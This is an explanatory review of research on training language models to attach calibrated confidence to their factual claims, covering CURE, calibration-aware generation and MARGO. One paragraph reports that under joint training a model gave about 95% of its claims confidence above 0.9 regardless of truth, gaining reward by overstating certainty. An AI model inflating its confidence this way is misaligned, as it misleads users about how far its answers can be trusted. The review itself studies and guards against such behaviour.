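*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces a method called CURE. The model thinks about the question, then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In a biography, for example, it might give 0.3 to a date it can't confirm. A program drops the claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, and the model writes its answer from the rest, showing its confidence beside each claim.

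After some training on the format, CURE trains confidence and accuracy separately. For confidence, a second model corrects the numbers in an output to match what VeriScore found, leaving the claims alone, and DPO teaches the model to prefer the corrected version. For accuracy, reinforcement learning uses the reward

R = Σ_k (z_k − ε),

where z_k is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it isn't, and ε is 0.6. A correct claim earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. The answer with 9 correct claims out of 10 earns 9 − 6 = 3, and the one with 28 out of 40 earns 28 − 24 = 4. Raising ε to 0.7 would reverse the order, with 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

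Liu and Wang also tried training confidence and accuracy together. The model then gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9, whether or not they were true. As training makes more claims correct, the model can easily earn reward by reporting high confidence. Accuracy on FactBench, a collection of chatbot requests, was only slightly lower than with separate training, at 83.9% compared with 84.4%. Separate training therefore mainly makes the confidence scores more useful.

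Those scores are still only a rough guide to whether a claim is correct. Given one correct and one wrong claim from FactBench, CURE gives the correct one the higher confidence about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On biographies the figure is 68%, slightly below the 69% that Liu and Wang got from the original model's token probabilities.

They report higher accuracy than Chen and colleagues on every collection used in both papers, but copied the older figures from the earlier paper. The two papers give different figures even for the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, shown before the arrow here.

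| Study | LongFact (%) | Biographies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 60.0 → 79.4 | 25.9 → 47.1 |
| Liu and Wang | 74.5 → 90.2 | 45.7 → 65.9 |

Chen and colleagues' model gained 19 and 21 points over its own starting point, and CURE gained 16 and 20 over its own. CURE could therefore appear better only because the two were scored differently. CURE's figures also describe its list of claims, since the checker skips extracting claims from finished text. They don't measure how well the paragraph written from that list explains anything.

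*Only Say What You Know* makes a fairer comparison. Its method, calibration-aware generation, puts a label after each step of the chain of thought instead of a number after each claim. To create training examples, the researchers had a model think and answer, then used VeriScore to mark each step as reliable, unreliable or impossible to verify. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer, keeping only facts from the reliable steps and adding nothing new. Rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers. The model then learned to produce the labelled reasoning and the cautious answer by itself.

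If the trained model's reasoning about jellyfish includes a ring of nerves and a small brain in each tentacle, the model should label the claim about brains unreliable and leave it out of the answer. The reasoning can include doubtful ideas as long as they stay out of the answer.

The researchers also trained the same models with Chen and colleagues' reward. The table gives averages over five collections, with recall measured as in F1@K.

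| Model | Measure | Before training (%) | Chen and colleagues' reward (%) | Calibration-aware generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Precision | 60.2 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 79.4 | 78.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Precision | 62.7 | 64.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Recall | 79.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | 62.9 | 63.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Recall | 67.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 |

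Calibration-aware generation raised precision by 8 to 11 points, with some loss of recall in the Qwen models. Chen and colleagues' reward barely changed precision, though it had gained 23 points in their own paper. This may be partly because these models could already think before this training, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the gain from a Llama model that couldn't. If so, some of the original gain came from learning to think, or from the examples used to teach it. The two studies also used different training questions and checkers. GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and checked the final claims, which could favour the new method.

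Answers became 56% to 63% shorter in the three Qwen models for which the paper reports lengths, and one model took 37% less time to finish. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that shortening alone would raise precision by only a few points. However, a reader who wanted a full explanation might have wanted some of the lost content.

An ablation gives the best available evidence that the content of the reasoning helped. Training Qwen3-14B on the cautious answers, without labels in its thoughts, raised its combined score for precision and recall from 67.5 to 69.7. Including the labels raised it to 73.1. The corresponding scores for Llama were 61.5, 67.8 and 71.8. Training on cautious answers therefore helped by itself, and labelling the reasoning added another 3 to 4 points.

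The model also evidently uses its own labels to select what to include in its answers. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in finished chains of thought, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

Supplying documents helped much more than any of this training. On biographies, calibration-aware generation raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 39.9 to 49.7, while giving the untrained model documents raised it to 84.4. The method still added 2 points when documents were supplied.

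### Comparing thinking with answering directly

If a model always thinks during training, it can't learn whether answering directly would have worked better. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* addresses this with a method called MARGO, so far only on short factual questions. On TriviaQA, thinking corrected Qwen3-8B's answer on 11.7% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 7.5%. In one case, thinking changed the model's answer about which country administers Christmas Island from Australia, which is correct, to the United Kingdom.

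MARGO has the model attempt each question eight times, six with thinking on and two with it off. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with a small additional bonus for the right format. Training then evaluates each attempt's reward relative to those of all eight, as DeepSeek did with R1 in groups of 16.

Suppose three of the six thinking attempts are correct. If they were compared only with one another, the correct ones would score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If both direct attempts are correct, the average reward rises to 0.25, and the thinking attempts score +0.77 and −1.29. Training then discourages the faulty thinking more than it encourages the good. If both direct attempts are wrong, the scores become +1.29 and −0.77, so the encouragement is stronger.

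The experiment includes both of the controls missing from Chen and colleagues' work. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, thinking off | 20.3 | 25.7 |
| None, thinking on | 22.8 | 27.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, thinking off | 21.1 | 26.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, thinking on | 23.3 | 27.9 |
| MARGO | 25.5 | 29.6 |

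Ordinary reinforcement learning added at most a point in either mode, and the thinking mode stayed one or two points ahead. MARGO added about two points more. This gain depended on training with questions on which one mode did clearly better than the other. With randomly chosen questions, the smaller model averaged 22.9%, no better than without training.

The study doesn't test MARGO against Chen and colleagues' reward, and its own reward needs a reference answer, which a question about jellyfish doesn't have. Replacing the right-or-wrong score with Chen and colleagues' reward would make the method usable for long answers. Each group would then contain some paragraphs written after thinking and some written directly, so a chain of thought would earn credit only when the paragraph after it was better than what the model could write without one.
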